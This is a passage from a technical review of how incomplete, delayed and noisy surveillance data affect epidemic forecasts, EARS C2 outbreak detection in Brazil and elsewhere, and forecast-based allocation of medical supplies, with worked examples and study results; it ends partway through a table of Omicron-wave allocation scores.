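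A forecasting model's average accuracy over a whole outbreak can hide periods when it is less accurate. Memon and colleagues note that reporting delays make an epidemic appear to respond late to an intervention. With such delays, a model could be accurate for most of an outbreak but wrong in the weeks after a school closure, when officials are deciding whether to extend it.

### Two models with the same equations and more noise

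SL-BiLEM and the TCN differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Rama, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*. They gave two forecasting models the same disease equations, which divide the population into 16 age groups.

One was a *physics-informed neural network* (PINN), whose training penalises outputs that break the equations. Once trained, it can quickly produce the epidemic curve for any reproduction number in its range. A second program then searches for the curves that best fit the data. The other was a conventional *mechanistic* model, which runs many random simulations and keeps those that resemble the observed epidemic.

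The researchers simulated a slower and a faster epidemic and added two levels of noise to the weekly counts. For large counts, the standard deviation of the noise was about 10% of the true value at the lower level and 14% at the higher one. They divided each model's WIS by that of a simple baseline, which centres its forecast on the latest count and bases its range on past weekly changes. A ratio below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

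In the slower epidemic, the extra noise raised the PINN's relative WIS from 0.224 to 0.345 and the mechanistic model's from 0.191 to 0.270. In the faster epidemic, the PINN's score rose from 0.126 to 0.212 and the mechanistic model's from 0.094 to 0.159. Both models still scored much better than the baseline, and the mechanistic model still scored better than the PINN.

These increases of 41% to 69% don't isolate the effect of noise on the models, because the baseline's score also changes when the data get noisier. Comparing the two models directly avoids this problem. In the slower epidemic, the PINN's WIS was 17% higher than the mechanistic model's with mild noise and 28% higher with strong noise. In the faster epidemic, it was about a third higher at both noise levels. The extra noise therefore reduced the PINN's accuracy more than the mechanistic model's in the slower epidemic, and about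 equally in the faster one. Each combination of epidemic and noise level had only one random dataset, so chance could explain this difference between the epidemics.

Rama had helped develop the flu forecaster on which this PINN is based, so the result does not reflect researchers favouring their own method. But the test was easy for both models because the simulated epidemics followed the equations that the models assumed.

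### Do complex models fail sooner than simple ones?

Rama and colleagues also tested both models on weekly deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave, where both did worse than the simple baseline. The PINN's WIS was 2.6 times the baseline's, and the mechanistic model's was 3.9 times. Neither model included the lockdown or any other change in behaviour, so the disease equations that had helped in the simulations now pushed the forecasts too high. During the growth phase and around the peak, both models predicted roughly twice the actual deaths one week ahead, and four to seven times the actual deaths three or four weeks ahead.

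Wang and colleagues found a similar danger for pattern-finding models when they trained models on periods with mild restrictions and tested them on a sudden lockdown. The TCN's RMSE rose by 1,142%, far more than under any of their injected data faults. RMSE rose by 120% for a basic disease model with a term for government policy, and by 53% for SL-BiLEM. Equations helped in this test because they accounted for the change in restrictions.

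*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of simple and complex forecasters, tested 15 models on 40 disease datasets. Chronos-2 and TimesFM had the best average ranks for short-term forecasts, 2.0 and 2.4 out of 15, while repeating the last value averaged 10.3. Both are *time-series foundation models*, which their developers trained on huge collections of data series so that they can forecast a new series without further training.

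A TCN had an average rank of 10.1, about the same as repeating the last value. Panja and colleagues used default settings, and careful tuning might have improved its rank. Still, the ranking suggests that Wang and colleagues chose a fairly weak comparison model for their tests on damaged data.

Many of the 40 datasets are short and full of zeros, so they are useful for testing models on sparse data. The table shows three of the sparsest. The score is the *mean absolute scaled error*, a model's average error divided by the average change from one observation to the next in the training data. Lower scores are better. N-BEATS is a neural network that the researchers trained separately on each dataset.

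| Dataset | Length | Share of zeros | Repeat last value | Chronos-2 | TimesFM | N-BEATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in Chile | 97 days | 71% | 1.17 | 1.31 | 1.83 | 24.24 |
| COVID-19 in China | 320 days | 75% | 1.80 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 18.38 |
| Zika in Mexico | 136 weeks | 75% | 1.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 8.77 |

The foundation models were less accurate than repeating the last value in Chile but much more accurate in China and Mexico, where zeros were even more common and the series longer. Panja and colleagues conclude that many zeros reduce accuracy most in small datasets. Chile is only one example, and the scaled error can become unstable with so few cases, but the methods ranked in the same order by RMSE there: 2.4 for repeating the last value, 3.5 for Chronos-2 and 6.3 for TimesFM.

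N-BEATS and foundation models are both complex, but N-BEATS failed badly on all three datasets, so complexity alone doesn't explain the results. Foundation models had already learned patterns from other series, while N-BEATS had to learn everything from a few hundred observations or fewer. Some traditional methods struggle too. Panja and colleagues left out vector autoregression, a standard statistical method that Adiga and colleagues used in Virginia, because long runs of zeros can make its estimates unreliable.

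A zero in sparse data may mean that nobody fell ill or that nobody sent a report, as with the all-zero medicine records in Sierra Leone. EpiCastBench tests how models handle zeros but doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also added no faults to the data, and it filled the gaps in the six datasets with missing values by repeating the last observation. Measuring how much accuracy models lose to faulty data would require damaging all 40 datasets by the same amounts and rerunning all 15 models. Until then, the safest guess is that a model that must learn a lot from little data will fail early as the data get worse, whether or not its design is complex.

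### Does the stated uncertainty widen when the data get worse?

A forecast based on poor data can still be useful if its prediction interval contains the true value as often as stated. Rama and colleagues tested this in their noise experiment by measuring coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the interval, at both noise levels.

| Epidemic and model | Coverage of 50% intervals, mild → strong noise | Coverage of 90% intervals, mild → strong noise |
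|---|---|---|
| Slower, PINN | 34% → 20% | 55% → 59% |
| Slower, mechanistic | 81% → 68% | 100% → 94% |
| Faster, PINN | 21% → 13% | 32% → 51% |
| Faster, mechanistic | 96% → 71% | 100% → 96% |

The PINN was overconfident throughout. Its 90% intervals did somewhat better under strong noise but still missed 41% to 49% of observations, and its 50% intervals got worse. The mechanistic model's intervals were too wide under mild noise, so their coverage moved closer to the right level when the noise increased. This improvement doesn't show that the model had detected the poorer data.

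The PINN's intervals are probably narrow for two reasons. They reflect uncertainty about the reproduction number and the timing of the epidemic, but not the randomness of transmission itself, which the mechanistic model simulates. The fitting program also assumes that counts vary only as much as they would by pure chance. For a week with 10,000 infections, that means a standard deviation of 100, or 1%. The injected noise was at least ten times larger, so the program treated noisy counts as precise measurements and produced a narrow range of epidemics.

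Wider intervals would not have been enough in London, because the models' intervals were centred on the wrong numbers. Although some were wide, the 90% intervals contained the actual deaths only 39% of the time for the PINN and 44% for the mechanistic model, compared with 79% for the baseline. When the researchers fitted the models to just the latest five weeks and weighted those weeks equally, the PINN's coverage rose to 62%, while the mechanistic model's fell to 36%.

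Chen and colleagues had more success with the 2019–20 American flu season, which COVID-19 disrupted. Their model, EPI-SST, calculates its uncertainty separately from its central forecast, and a penalty in training discourages extreme values. Averaged over three training runs, its calibration error, the gap between the stated and actual coverage of its prediction intervals, was 57% lower than that of the best competing model. Its central forecasts were no better than its competitors'. The season was abnormal, but the researchers did not deliberately degrade the data, so it is unclear whether the intervals would widen if reports were missing.

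Most of the other experiments didn't measure how damaged data affect prediction intervals. Wang and colleagues reported only RMSE for their damaged data, and Panja and colleagues scored only single-number forecasts. A hospital manager who reserves beds up to the top of a 90% interval expects to run short in about one week in 20. The manager couldn't use either set of results to estimate how often that would happen with a fifth of the data missing.

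## How many outbreak warnings come late or never when reports are incomplete?

Missing reports affect an outbreak detector differently from a forecast because a detector either issues a warning or doesn't. If a tenth of the reports are missing, a forecast may come out about a tenth too low. A detector may still issue its warning, or it may issue none, depending on how close the complete count was to the threshold.

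### How the EARS C2 detector works

CDC developed the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), a family of simple detectors, for places with only a short run of past data. Its C2 version compares the latest count with a recent baseline period. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formula:

**C2 = (latest count − baseline mean) ÷ baseline standard deviation**

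The detector raises a warning when C2 is above 3, meaning the latest count is more than three standard deviations above the baseline mean. The baseline covers seven days or weeks, from the ninth to the third before the latest one. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks* calls the two periods between the baseline and the latest count a *guard band*. This gap keeps the first counts of a slowly growing outbreak out of the baseline, where they would raise the threshold and keep later counts from triggering a warning.

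Because the threshold depends on the standard deviation, it adapts to each place. A district that averages 100 cases a week gets a threshold of 130 if the standard deviation is 10, but 109 if it is 3. In a very quiet place the standard deviation can fall almost to zero, and then one extra patient sets off a warning. New York City's health department tested a modified C2 that keeps the standard deviation at 1 or above, according to *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*. The modified version also adjusts for the total number of emergency department visits. This should help when records go missing, because 10 fever cases in 100 visits is the same proportion as 20 in 200.

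### A worked example

Suppose the district with a threshold of 130 has an outbreak with true weekly counts of 110, 125, 140 and 170. The table shows when C2 would raise its first warning. The threshold stays fixed for all four weeks to keep the arithmetic simple, although C2 would normally recalculate it each week.

| Reports that have arrived | Threshold | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | First warning |
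|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 130 | 110 | 125 | **140** | 170 | Week 3 |
| 80% of recent reports, full baseline | 130 | 88 | 100 | 112 | **136** | Week 4 |
| 70% of recent reports, full baseline | 130 | 77 | 88 | 98 | 119 | None |
| 80% of recent and baseline reports | 104 | 88 | 100 | **112** | 136 | Week 3 |
| 70% of recent and baseline reports | 91 | 77 | 88 | **98** | 119 | Week 3 |

If more than about 7% of recent reports are missing, the detector gives no warning in week 3, and the warning comes a week late. If more than about 24% are missing, it gives no warning in week 4 either, so none comes in these four weeks even though cases have risen by 70%.

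In the last two rows the baseline is as incomplete as the recent counts, and the delay disappears. The warning would be slightly less reliable with real data, because chance variation is larger relative to a small count. If the counts vary only by chance, a baseline averaging 70 has a standard deviation of about 8.4 rather than 7, which raises the threshold from 91 to 95. The week 3 count of 98 exceeds that by only three cases, so a small chance drop in the count would delay the warning.

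A difference in completeness between the newest week and the baseline therefore hurts C2 most. Reporting delays create this difference, and the guard band widens it slightly by pushing the baseline further into the past.

### How complete is the newest week?

*Surveillance of severe acute respiratory infections using ICD-10 diagnosis codes* compared early counts of Danish hospital admissions in the winter of 2023–24 with the counts four months later. One day after a week ended, the data contained between 41% and 62% of the final number, rising to 87% to 93% after eight days and 96% to 99% after 29 days. The day-old data missed a real rise in admissions between weeks 48 and 49, and seemed most vulnerable to late updates when hospitals were busy, which is when there is most to detect.

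The detector in the worked example would raise no warning in the four weeks if it used a full baseline and day-old data as incomplete as Denmark's. With eight-day-old data, it would flag week 3 at best and week 4 at worst. But waiting an extra week for better data adds a week to the agency's detection delay.

*Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011* describes a national detector that avoided the mismatch by counting reports by the date they entered the database, for both the current week and past weeks. If laboratories usually take three weeks to identify an organism, each week's total, current or past, consists largely of specimens from three weeks earlier, so the totals are comparable, as in the last rows of the worked example.

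Struchen, Vial and Andersson (2017), in *Value of evidence from syndromic surveillance with cumulative evidence*, say that most surveillance systems use the date they receive the data, often because they don't know when the patient fell ill. The main drawback is that detection becomes less sensitive and specific. Cases that began in the same week may be spread over several weeks of reports, which flattens the peak. A laboratory that clears a backlog after a holiday can also create a peak where there was no outbreak. Agencies that know both dates can instead use a nowcast to estimate the cases not yet reported before running the detector.

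### The Brazilian study of late and missing reports

Brazil has tested C2 nationally on incomplete data. ÆSOP, the Alert-Early System of Outbreaks with Pandemic Potential, runs C2 on weekly counts of visits to public primary care clinics for influenza-like illness. The Rockefeller Foundation, one of ÆSOP's funders, reports in *In Brazil, Data Saves Lives* that the system began with a pilot in the state of Amazonas in 2024 and reached three more states in 2025. Brazil's health ministry then paid to add another 14 in 2026, and the foundation expected the system to cover nearly 75% of municipalities by the end of that year.

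Municipalities have to register clinic visits to receive federal money, but they only need to do so once a month, and they have four months to amend each submission. ÆSOP reads the database every week, so a municipality can follow all the rules and still have nothing in the database for the most recent weeks.

Florentino and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Primary Health Care Data Quality on Infectious Disease Surveillance*, measured how late records affect outbreak warnings. They ran the detector on the data as first seen each week and on a later version that included the late records, covering all 5,570 Brazilian municipalities from 10 October 2023 to 10 March 2024. They used the warnings from the later version, a median of four per municipality, as the reference.

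Only 12,538 of the reference warnings, or 65%, also appeared in real time. Roughly 6,700 did not.

The team then asked whether a simple check on data quality could identify the municipalities where the detector was more trustworthy. Their *data quality index* has two parts, both calculated over the latest eight weeks:

- *Completeness* is the share of weeks with at least one recorded visit. A municipality with records in seven of the eight weeks scores 87.5%.
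- *Timeliness* is the share of records that staff entered within two weeks of the visit. If they entered 900 of 1,000 records in that time, the municipality scores 90%.

A municipality's data are "suitable" if completeness is 100% and timeliness is at least 80%. In real time, 76.7% of reference warnings appeared where completeness was 100%, and 80.4% appeared where the data were suitable. In municipalities that had suitable data in at least four-fifths of weeks, 82.3% appeared.

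Even where the data passed the check, about one in five reference warnings failed to appear on time, probably in part because both rules are lenient. A municipality counts as complete if one clinic records one visit every week, even if half its clinics send nothing. The timeliness rule allows two weeks for data entry, but C2 tests the newest week. If 10% of records arrive in the first week and another 75% in the second, the municipality passes with 85%, but C2 has only a tenth of the newest week's visits to test. Other mismatches probably came from counts close to the threshold, where a few late records were enough to change whether C2 gave a warning.

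### Late, missing or false?

The 65% figure doesn't separate late warnings from ones that never came, because Florentino and colleagues counted a match only when both versions of the data produced a warning in the same week. If most of the other 35% came a week later, the system is slower than it looks on complete data but still useful, whereas if most never came, a health department would be missing about a third of the warnings when it could act on them.

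The researchers also didn't report how many warnings appeared only in the real-time data. Incomplete reports can also cause false warnings. In the worked example, a baseline with 70% of its reports gives a threshold of 91. If the clinics then report all 100 cases from an ordinary week, the detector raises a false warning.

The rise from 65% to 80.4% came from leaving out municipalities with poor data, which produces no additional warnings. In the median week, 29% of municipalities failed the quality check, and in a quarter of weeks at least 46% did. If the municipalities that passed accounted for 60% to 70% of the reference warnings, only about 30% to 40% of the warnings in the others appeared on time. Officials can use the index to identify where not to rely on the detector, but they then need some other way to find outbreaks in those places.

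Florentino and colleagues also chose the cut-offs of 100% and 80% because they gave the best match, then reported the match on the same data, which tends to make a method look more accurate than it is. The effect is probably small here, since they set only two cut-offs using thousands of warnings, but testing the same cut-offs on a later season would have been fairer.

A bigger concern is that municipalities with good records may have other advantages that make detection easier, such as being larger or having more staff and steadier counts. If so, a municipality that improved its data entry would not necessarily reach 80%.

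### Were the reference warnings outbreaks?

Complete data can show what the detector would have done with every report, but they can't confirm that there was an outbreak. Lescano and colleagues point out that measuring a detector's true performance requires outbreak investigations and a second detection system for comparison.

ÆSOP's developers, Cerqueira-Silva, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), had made a similar comparison with hospital data in *Early warning system using primary health care data*. They found 119 unusual rises in respiratory admissions between January and July 2023 across Brazil's 510 "immediate regions", which are groups of neighbouring municipalities. C2 raised a warning one to three weeks before 81 of these rises (68%) and within a week after the start of eight more. It missed the other 30 (25%).

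False alarms were a much bigger problem. Of 1,185 C2 warnings, only 135 (11.4%) came during a rise in admissions or in the three weeks before one.

This is a harsh test in some ways. An outbreak of mild illness can fill clinics without filling hospitals, and the study would count a warning about it as false. C2 also makes no allowance for the season, so it can react to the ordinary yearly increase in coughs and fevers. And the researchers set the threshold at the level that counts should exceed 5% of the time. For a bell-shaped distribution, that is about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, which is more sensitive than the standard three. But a stricter setting of 1% didn't help. C2 then missed 40 of the 119 rises, and still only 11% of its warnings matched a rise.

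These results make the 35% loss of warnings in real time harder to interpret. If most of the reference warnings were false alarms, the loss may have done little harm, unless the lost warnings included those for most of the real outbreaks. That seems less likely, because a large outbreak pushes the count far above the threshold and can still trigger a warning when many reports are missing. Florentino and colleagues did not compare the lost warnings with admissions, so this is a guess.

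A dengue version of the system did better when tested against an independent reference. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* (Santos-Silva, Florentino and colleagues, 2025) compared C2 warnings from clinic visits with outbreaks in a separate database, to which doctors must report every suspected dengue case. The detector used a 12-week baseline and a much stricter threshold of about 3.1 standard deviations. It caught 75% of outbreaks in municipalities with up to 50,000 people and 90% in those with more than 100,000. Between 34% and 38% of its warnings were linked to an outbreak, depending on the size of the municipality.

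The warnings came before 48.5% of outbreaks when the researchers defined an outbreak as 100 cases per 100,000 people over eight weeks, and before 68.4% when they raised the threshold to 300. Part of that difference arises because cases take longer to reach the higher threshold, which leaves more time for a warning.

Santos-Silva and colleagues ran this test on past records, so the lead times may be shorter in practice. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* warns that finalised data give a "best case" lead time. If an indicator rises two weeks before cases do but takes one week to reach the agency, the useful lead is one week. But the dengue notifications also arrive late, so the clinic data could keep their advantage over the existing system even if both are slower in practice.

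### Detectors that go back over earlier days

C2 tests each week only once, when it is the newest. In the worked example with 80% of recent reports, the count for week 3 eventually reaches 140, above the threshold, but by then C2 is testing a later week. One remedy is to test recent days again as their late reports come in. Another is to add up weak evidence from several days or several kinds of data.

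Struchen and colleagues compared these approaches using two sets of Swiss cattle records, one of deaths on farms and one of perinatal deaths (stillbirths and deaths in the first week of life). Farmers reported over 80% of the farm deaths and over 70% of the perinatal deaths within seven days. The researchers simulated 200 series of normal deaths with the same seasonal pattern, added small or large outbreaks, and delayed the reports by up to 14 days.

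Their "classical" detector works much like C2. It calculates how unusual each recent day's count is, in standard deviations, and tests the day again as more reports arrive. It combines the two streams with this formula:

**combined score = √(farm score² + perinatal score²)**

If both scores are 3, the combined score is 4.2. That exceeds the warning threshold of 3.9 that the researchers used with delayed data, although neither score would reach it alone. The detector treats negative scores as zero because squaring them would make an unusually low count look like an outbreak.

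The other detector uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities as evidence comes in. It calculates the *value of evidence*:

**value of evidence = odds of an outbreak after seeing the data ÷ odds before seeing them**

If the odds of an outbreak were 1 to 100 before and are 1 to 5 now, the value of evidence is 20. The calculation combines the last 30 days and allows for reports that are expected but have not yet arrived, so it can raise a warning after several days of moderately high counts, even if no single day stands out.

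Struchen and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that the typical simulated series had no false alarm in the 336 days outside the outbreak. In the rows with delayed reports, both detectors adjusted for the delay using the usual reporting times.

| Detector and reports | Small outbreaks detected | Median days to detection | Large outbreaks detected | Median days to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
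| Classical, no delay | 57.5% | 11 | 93% | 5 |
| Classical, delayed | 52% | 23.5 | 94.5% | 7 |
| Value of evidence, no delay | 92% | 7 | 99.5% | 4 |
| Value of evidence, delayed | 92% | 7.5 | 99% | 5 |

Late reports delay warnings of large outbreaks by one or two days with either detector. They delay warnings of small outbreaks by half a day with the Bayesian detector and by more than 12 days with the classical detector.

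The 12-day figure exaggerates how much later the classical detector's warnings came. That detector caught only 52% of the small outbreaks, and the researchers recorded each missed one as taking 31 days. Its median is therefore close to the time of its slowest detections, and missing a few more outbreaks could raise it by many days. The Bayesian detector caught 92% of the small outbreaks, and this difference in detection rate is clearer evidence that it is better.

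The researchers also gave that detector the true pattern of reporting delays, which never changed, and a rough description of the simulated outbreaks. When they configured it for large, steep outbreaks, it detected fewer of the small ones, although the time to detection hardly changed. A real agency would have to estimate the delays, which might lengthen during an outbreak, as they seemed to in Denmark.

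*Improved Disease Outbreak Detection from Out-of-sequence measurements* (Rosato, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes an outbreak detector that can use late reports. The detector is a *particle filter*, a program that simulates many possible histories of an epidemic, each with a guess about whether an outbreak is under way, and gives more weight to those that fit the data. If a report about Monday arrives on Thursday, a standard particle filter ignores it because it has already simulated Monday. The new version goes back a fixed number of days, simulates those days again with all the data now available, and then updates its estimate of whether there is an outbreak today.

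In simulations, a filter that uses late reports detected outbreaks more accurately and sooner, with fewer false alarms, than the standard filter. The standard filter discards late reports, though, so it is a fairly weak baseline. The new filter can also use only reports that arrive within a chosen number of days, so with a seven-day window it still misses a report that is ten days late.

### Does it help to combine many weak data streams?

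Extra data streams are most useful when the main one is poor. In *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025) tested whether a detector called LRTrend could find 488 sustained rises in 152 hospital regions, using 12 streams of American COVID-19 data from January 2021 to June 2022. They allowed a false-positive rate of 5%. LRTrend estimates the recent growth rate in each stream and how likely such growth would be by chance, then combines the results into one test.

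The three strongest data streams were hospital admissions, confirmed cases and insurance claims for COVID-19. With three weeks of data at a time, each could detect 80% to 95% of the rises, with an average delay of less than two weeks. Medium-strength streams, such as doctor visits, detected 30% to 50%. Weak ones, such as the share of antigen tests that were positive, typically detected fewer than 20% and had delays of over a month, partly because each missed rise counted as a 60-day delay.

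Combining streams improved detection over the best single stream by an average of 2% for the strong group, 21% for the medium group and 50% for the weak group. It also made detection more even across the country. Doctor visits alone worked badly in much of the West Coast, the Northeast and the Midwest, possibly because patients there used telemedicine. Adding the other streams in the medium group removed much of the difference between regions.

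The comparison favored the strong streams, because Lyu and colleagues used later data from the same three streams to decide when a rise had really happened. The gains for the medium and weak groups are more convincing, since none of those streams were used to make that decision. But the experiment didn't remove reports on purpose, so it can't show how many warnings a combined detector would preserve during a reporting failure. It would probably preserve few if the same failure affected every stream, as when the 2025 government shutdown interrupted many federal feeds.

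### When most places send no data at all

Many agencies can't afford to test for a disease everywhere, so they often rely on *sentinel sites*, a fixed set of clinics or laboratories that report regularly. Even if these sites report completely and promptly, an outbreak elsewhere produces no data.

*Adaptive Sequential Surveillance of Infectious Diseases Under Limited Sampling Capacity* (Xiao, Presanis and colleagues, 2026) simulated outbreaks on a grid of 169 locations over 60 weeks. An agency could test people in only 25 or 35 locations each week. An outbreak began in a location when more than 10% of its people were infected. The agency detected the outbreak if it tested there before the outbreak ended and more than 10% of the people tested were positive. The researchers compared several ways of choosing which locations to test and ran each simulation 50 times.

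The simplest strategies kept the same sites throughout or picked new ones at random every week. The *adaptive* strategies used a statistical model to predict next week's risk everywhere, including in places that nobody had tested recently. One strategy chose sites in proportion to their predicted risk. With this strategy, if the model wrongly rates a place as safe, the agency seldom tests there and has little chance to discover the mistake.

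Another strategy also gave some priority to places that looked safe but had risky neighbours, using a *frontier score*:

**frontier score = (neighbours' average risk − own risk) × neighbours' average risk**

A place's frontier score is its neighbours' average predicted risk minus its own, multiplied by the neighbours' average. The score is zero if the place is at least as risky as its neighbours. A place with a predicted risk of 0.1 whose neighbours average 0.6 scores 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. If its own risk were 0.5, it would score 0.06. In the main test, the frontier score determined 10% of a place's chance of selection and the predicted risk determined the rest.

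| How the agency chose 35 of 169 locations | Outbreaks detected | Detected in the week they began | Detected by the following week | Mean delay, detected outbreaks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sites every week | 20.5% | 18.9% | 20.5% | 0.08 weeks |
| At random | 64.9% | 19.1% | 35.1% | 1.78 weeks |
| By predicted risk | 79.1% | 35.8% | 53.7% | 1.20 weeks |
| By predicted risk and frontier score | 81.9% | 40.0% | 59.6% | 1.04 weeks |

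The 35 fixed sites make up 20.7% of the grid and detected 20.5% of outbreaks. They detected almost every outbreak at their own locations and none elsewhere. Their mean delay of about half a day was by far the shortest, but it excludes every outbreak they missed.

The choice of locations mattered more than their number. With 25 locations a week, the frontier strategy detected 70.6% of outbreaks with a mean delay of 1.54 weeks, which was better than random testing with 35. Testing at 25 fixed sites detected just 14.6%.

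The simulation probably underestimates how well sentinel sites work. Xiao and colleagues counted an outbreak in each location as a separate event, although all were part of one epidemic wave. A real health department that saw infections surge at a sentinel clinic would warn neighbouring towns without waiting to test there. Real networks can also be larger. One in England includes almost a third of general practices.

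The adaptive strategies also had favourable conditions. Every location had 100,000 people and could test 2,000 of them a week, and the results came back in time to plan the next round. Moving a testing team to new places every week would be harder than collecting reports from the same clinics. If results took two weeks to arrive, the model would be choosing locations based on outdated data and would probably lose some of its advantage over random testing.

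## How do faulty data misdirect scarce resources?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used short-term forecasts of new cases to help allocate medical resources, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*. Such allocation depends mainly on how places compare with one another, so a large forecast error can be harmless if it leaves that comparison unchanged, while even a small error that alters it can send supplies to the wrong place.

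### How the allocation score works

RMSE and the WIS measure how close a forecast came to the observed figures, but not how well a decision based on it turned out. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure for decisions about how to divide a fixed supply among several places. Its *allocation score* is the unmet need that perfect foresight would have avoided. The score is meant to be in units that decision-makers understand. For example, a score of 40 could mean that 40 patients went without a ventilator while 40 ventilators stood unused elsewhere.

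The calculation starts with the loss from unmet need:

**loss = *L* × sum over all places of max(0, need − allocation)**

*L* is the harm from one unit of unmet need, which the researchers assume is the same everywhere. If *L* is 1, a place that needs 12 units and gets 9 adds 3 to the loss, and a place that needs 5 and gets 9 adds nothing. Three of the second place's four spare units could have covered the first place's shortage.

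An agency has to divide its supply before it knows the need, so the best it can do is minimise the loss that the forecast leads it to expect. Suppose it considers moving one unit from place A to place B. The extra unit helps B only if B would otherwise have run short, so the expected benefit is B's forecast chance of a shortage. The expected cost is A's chance. If B has a 30% chance of running short and A has a 10% chance, the move prevents 0.3 units of unmet need on average and causes 0.1. The agency should keep moving units until the two chances are equal:

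**chance that need exceeds allocation = the same in every place**

**sum of all allocations = *K*, the supply**

The second condition determines the shared chance, which is lower everywhere when the supply is larger. This solution was already well known in inventory management.

Once the real need is known, the last step removes the shortage that nobody could have prevented:

**allocation score = total unmet need − max(0, total need − *K*)**

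The best possible score is zero, which means that the forecast led to a division as good as one made with perfect foresight.

The score only makes sense for supplies that meet a need without changing it, such as hospital beds, oxygen and ventilators. Vaccines would need a more complicated version because they reduce the number of people who later fall ill where they are sent. The score also doesn't account for fairness, so an allocation that leaves one poor district with the whole shortage can score as well as one that spreads it evenly.

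### A worked example

Gerding and colleagues illustrate the score with two places whose forecasts are *exponential distributions*, in which small needs are most likely and larger ones are steadily less likely. The scale σ of each distribution is its average need, and the chance that need exceeds *x* units is e^(−*x*/σ). The scale is 1 for the first place and 4 for the second.

The two places have the same chance of a shortage when the second gets four times as much as the first. With 10 units to divide, the first gets 2 and the second gets 8, and each has a forecast shortage risk of e^(−2), or about 14%.

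The actual needs are 1 and 10, so the first place has one unit left over and the second is two units short. Since the total need is 11 and the supply is 10, one unit of shortage was unavoidable, and the allocation score is 2 − 1, or 1. The second place needed ten times as much as the first, but the forecast ratio was four to one.

The published example contains no data faults. The table includes a separate calculation that uses the same formulas but halves one or both forecasts, as under-reporting might.

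| Forecast average needs | Allocation | Unmet need | Allocation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 (original) | 2 and 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 2 (both halved) | 2 and 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 (second halved) | 3.3 and 6.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 and 4 (first halved) | 1.1 and 8.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Halving both forecasts changes nothing, because the second place still appears to need four times as much as the first. Uneven corruption does harm, and the score more than doubles when only the second forecast is halved.

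In the last row, the data fault improved the allocation because the original forecast had underrated the second place's relative need, and the fault happened to shift the shares in the right direction. A single outbreak can therefore make bad data look harmless or even helpful. If the original forecast is correct and the agency repeats the decision many times, halving only the second place's forecast raises average unmet need by 17%, and halving only the first place's raises it by 13%.

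### When bad data matter most

The damage also depends on the size of the supply. The next table repeats the calculation with different supplies, keeping the needs at 1 and 10.

| Units available | Score with the original forecast | Score with the second forecast halved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 13 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |

With only two units, both places run short whatever the agency does, and every unit gets used. With 15, even the distorted division covers everyone. Faulty data do the most harm when supply is close to total need, because every unit left unused in one place then causes a shortage in another. Gerding and colleagues describe the same pattern for forecasts in general. An agency that tests an allocation tool only in a quiet season, with full warehouses, could easily conclude that its data are good enough.

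### When equal under-reporting still does harm

Halving both forecasts was harmless in the example only because they had the same shape. Suppose instead that 20 units are split between clinic A, which needs exactly 10 every week, and clinic B, whose weekly need follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. With correct forecasts, A gets 10, because it is certain to use all of them, and B gets the other 10.

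If both clinics report half their need, A seems to need exactly 5 units. The program gives A those 5 and sends the remaining 15 to B in case B has a week of unusually high need. If both clinics then need 10, A is 5 units short and B has 5 left over, so the allocation score rises from 0 to 5. A simpler rule that divided supplies in proportion to average need would have given each clinic 10, with or without the fault. Using the whole forecast normally helps, but here it made the tool more sensitive to the under-reporting.

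The allocation score treats the supply as fixed, but equal under-reporting also matters when an agency decides how much to buy. Gerding and colleagues describe a standard rule for purchases. If each unit costs *C* and each unit of unmet need costs *L*, the best order leaves a chance of shortage equal to *C* ÷ *L*. Suppose a place's need follows an exponential distribution with an average of 4 units, and each unit of unmet need costs ten times as much as a unit of supply. The best order is then 9.2 units, which leaves a 10% chance of running out. If under-reporting halves the forecast, the agency orders 4.6 units, and the real chance of running out is 32%.

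The WIS is equivalent to averaging the losses from many purchasing decisions like this one, with different costs. That helps explain why it can rank forecasts differently from the allocation score. A forecast that is too low everywhere by the same proportion leads to bad purchases, which worsens its WIS, but it may still divide an existing stock well.

Buying too much can also cause harm. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) reports that many hospitals responded to forecasts early in the COVID-19 pandemic by adding ordinary and intensive-care beds, which displaced planned surgery and other treatment. A fault that inflates every forecast could therefore harm patients who don't have the disease, and the allocation score would not measure that harm.

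### Dividing 15,000 units during the Omicron wave

Gerding and colleagues applied their score to forecasts that many research teams had submitted to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, predicting daily hospital admissions during the huge Omicron wave of winter 2021–22. For each week, they imagined an official dividing 15,000 units of a medical resource among the 50 states and Washington, DC, two weeks ahead. They assumed that each new admission would need one unit. The supply was more than enough before and after the wave but too small at its peak.

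They also tested two simple methods. One was the Hub's baseline model, which assumes that the latest count will continue, with a range of uncertainty around it. The other divided the supply by population share, without using disease data. The table shows averages over 13 weeks for population shares and six of the nine forecasters that took part every week.

| Method | Mean allocation score | Mean WIS |
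|---|---|---|
| Hub's main ensemble | 389 | 70 |
| Division by population | 464 | – |
| Hub's "trained" ensemble | 483 | 87 |
| CU-select | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns, another team's ensemble | 526 | 67 |
| Baseline (latest count continues) | 594 | 93 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 1,473 | 155 |

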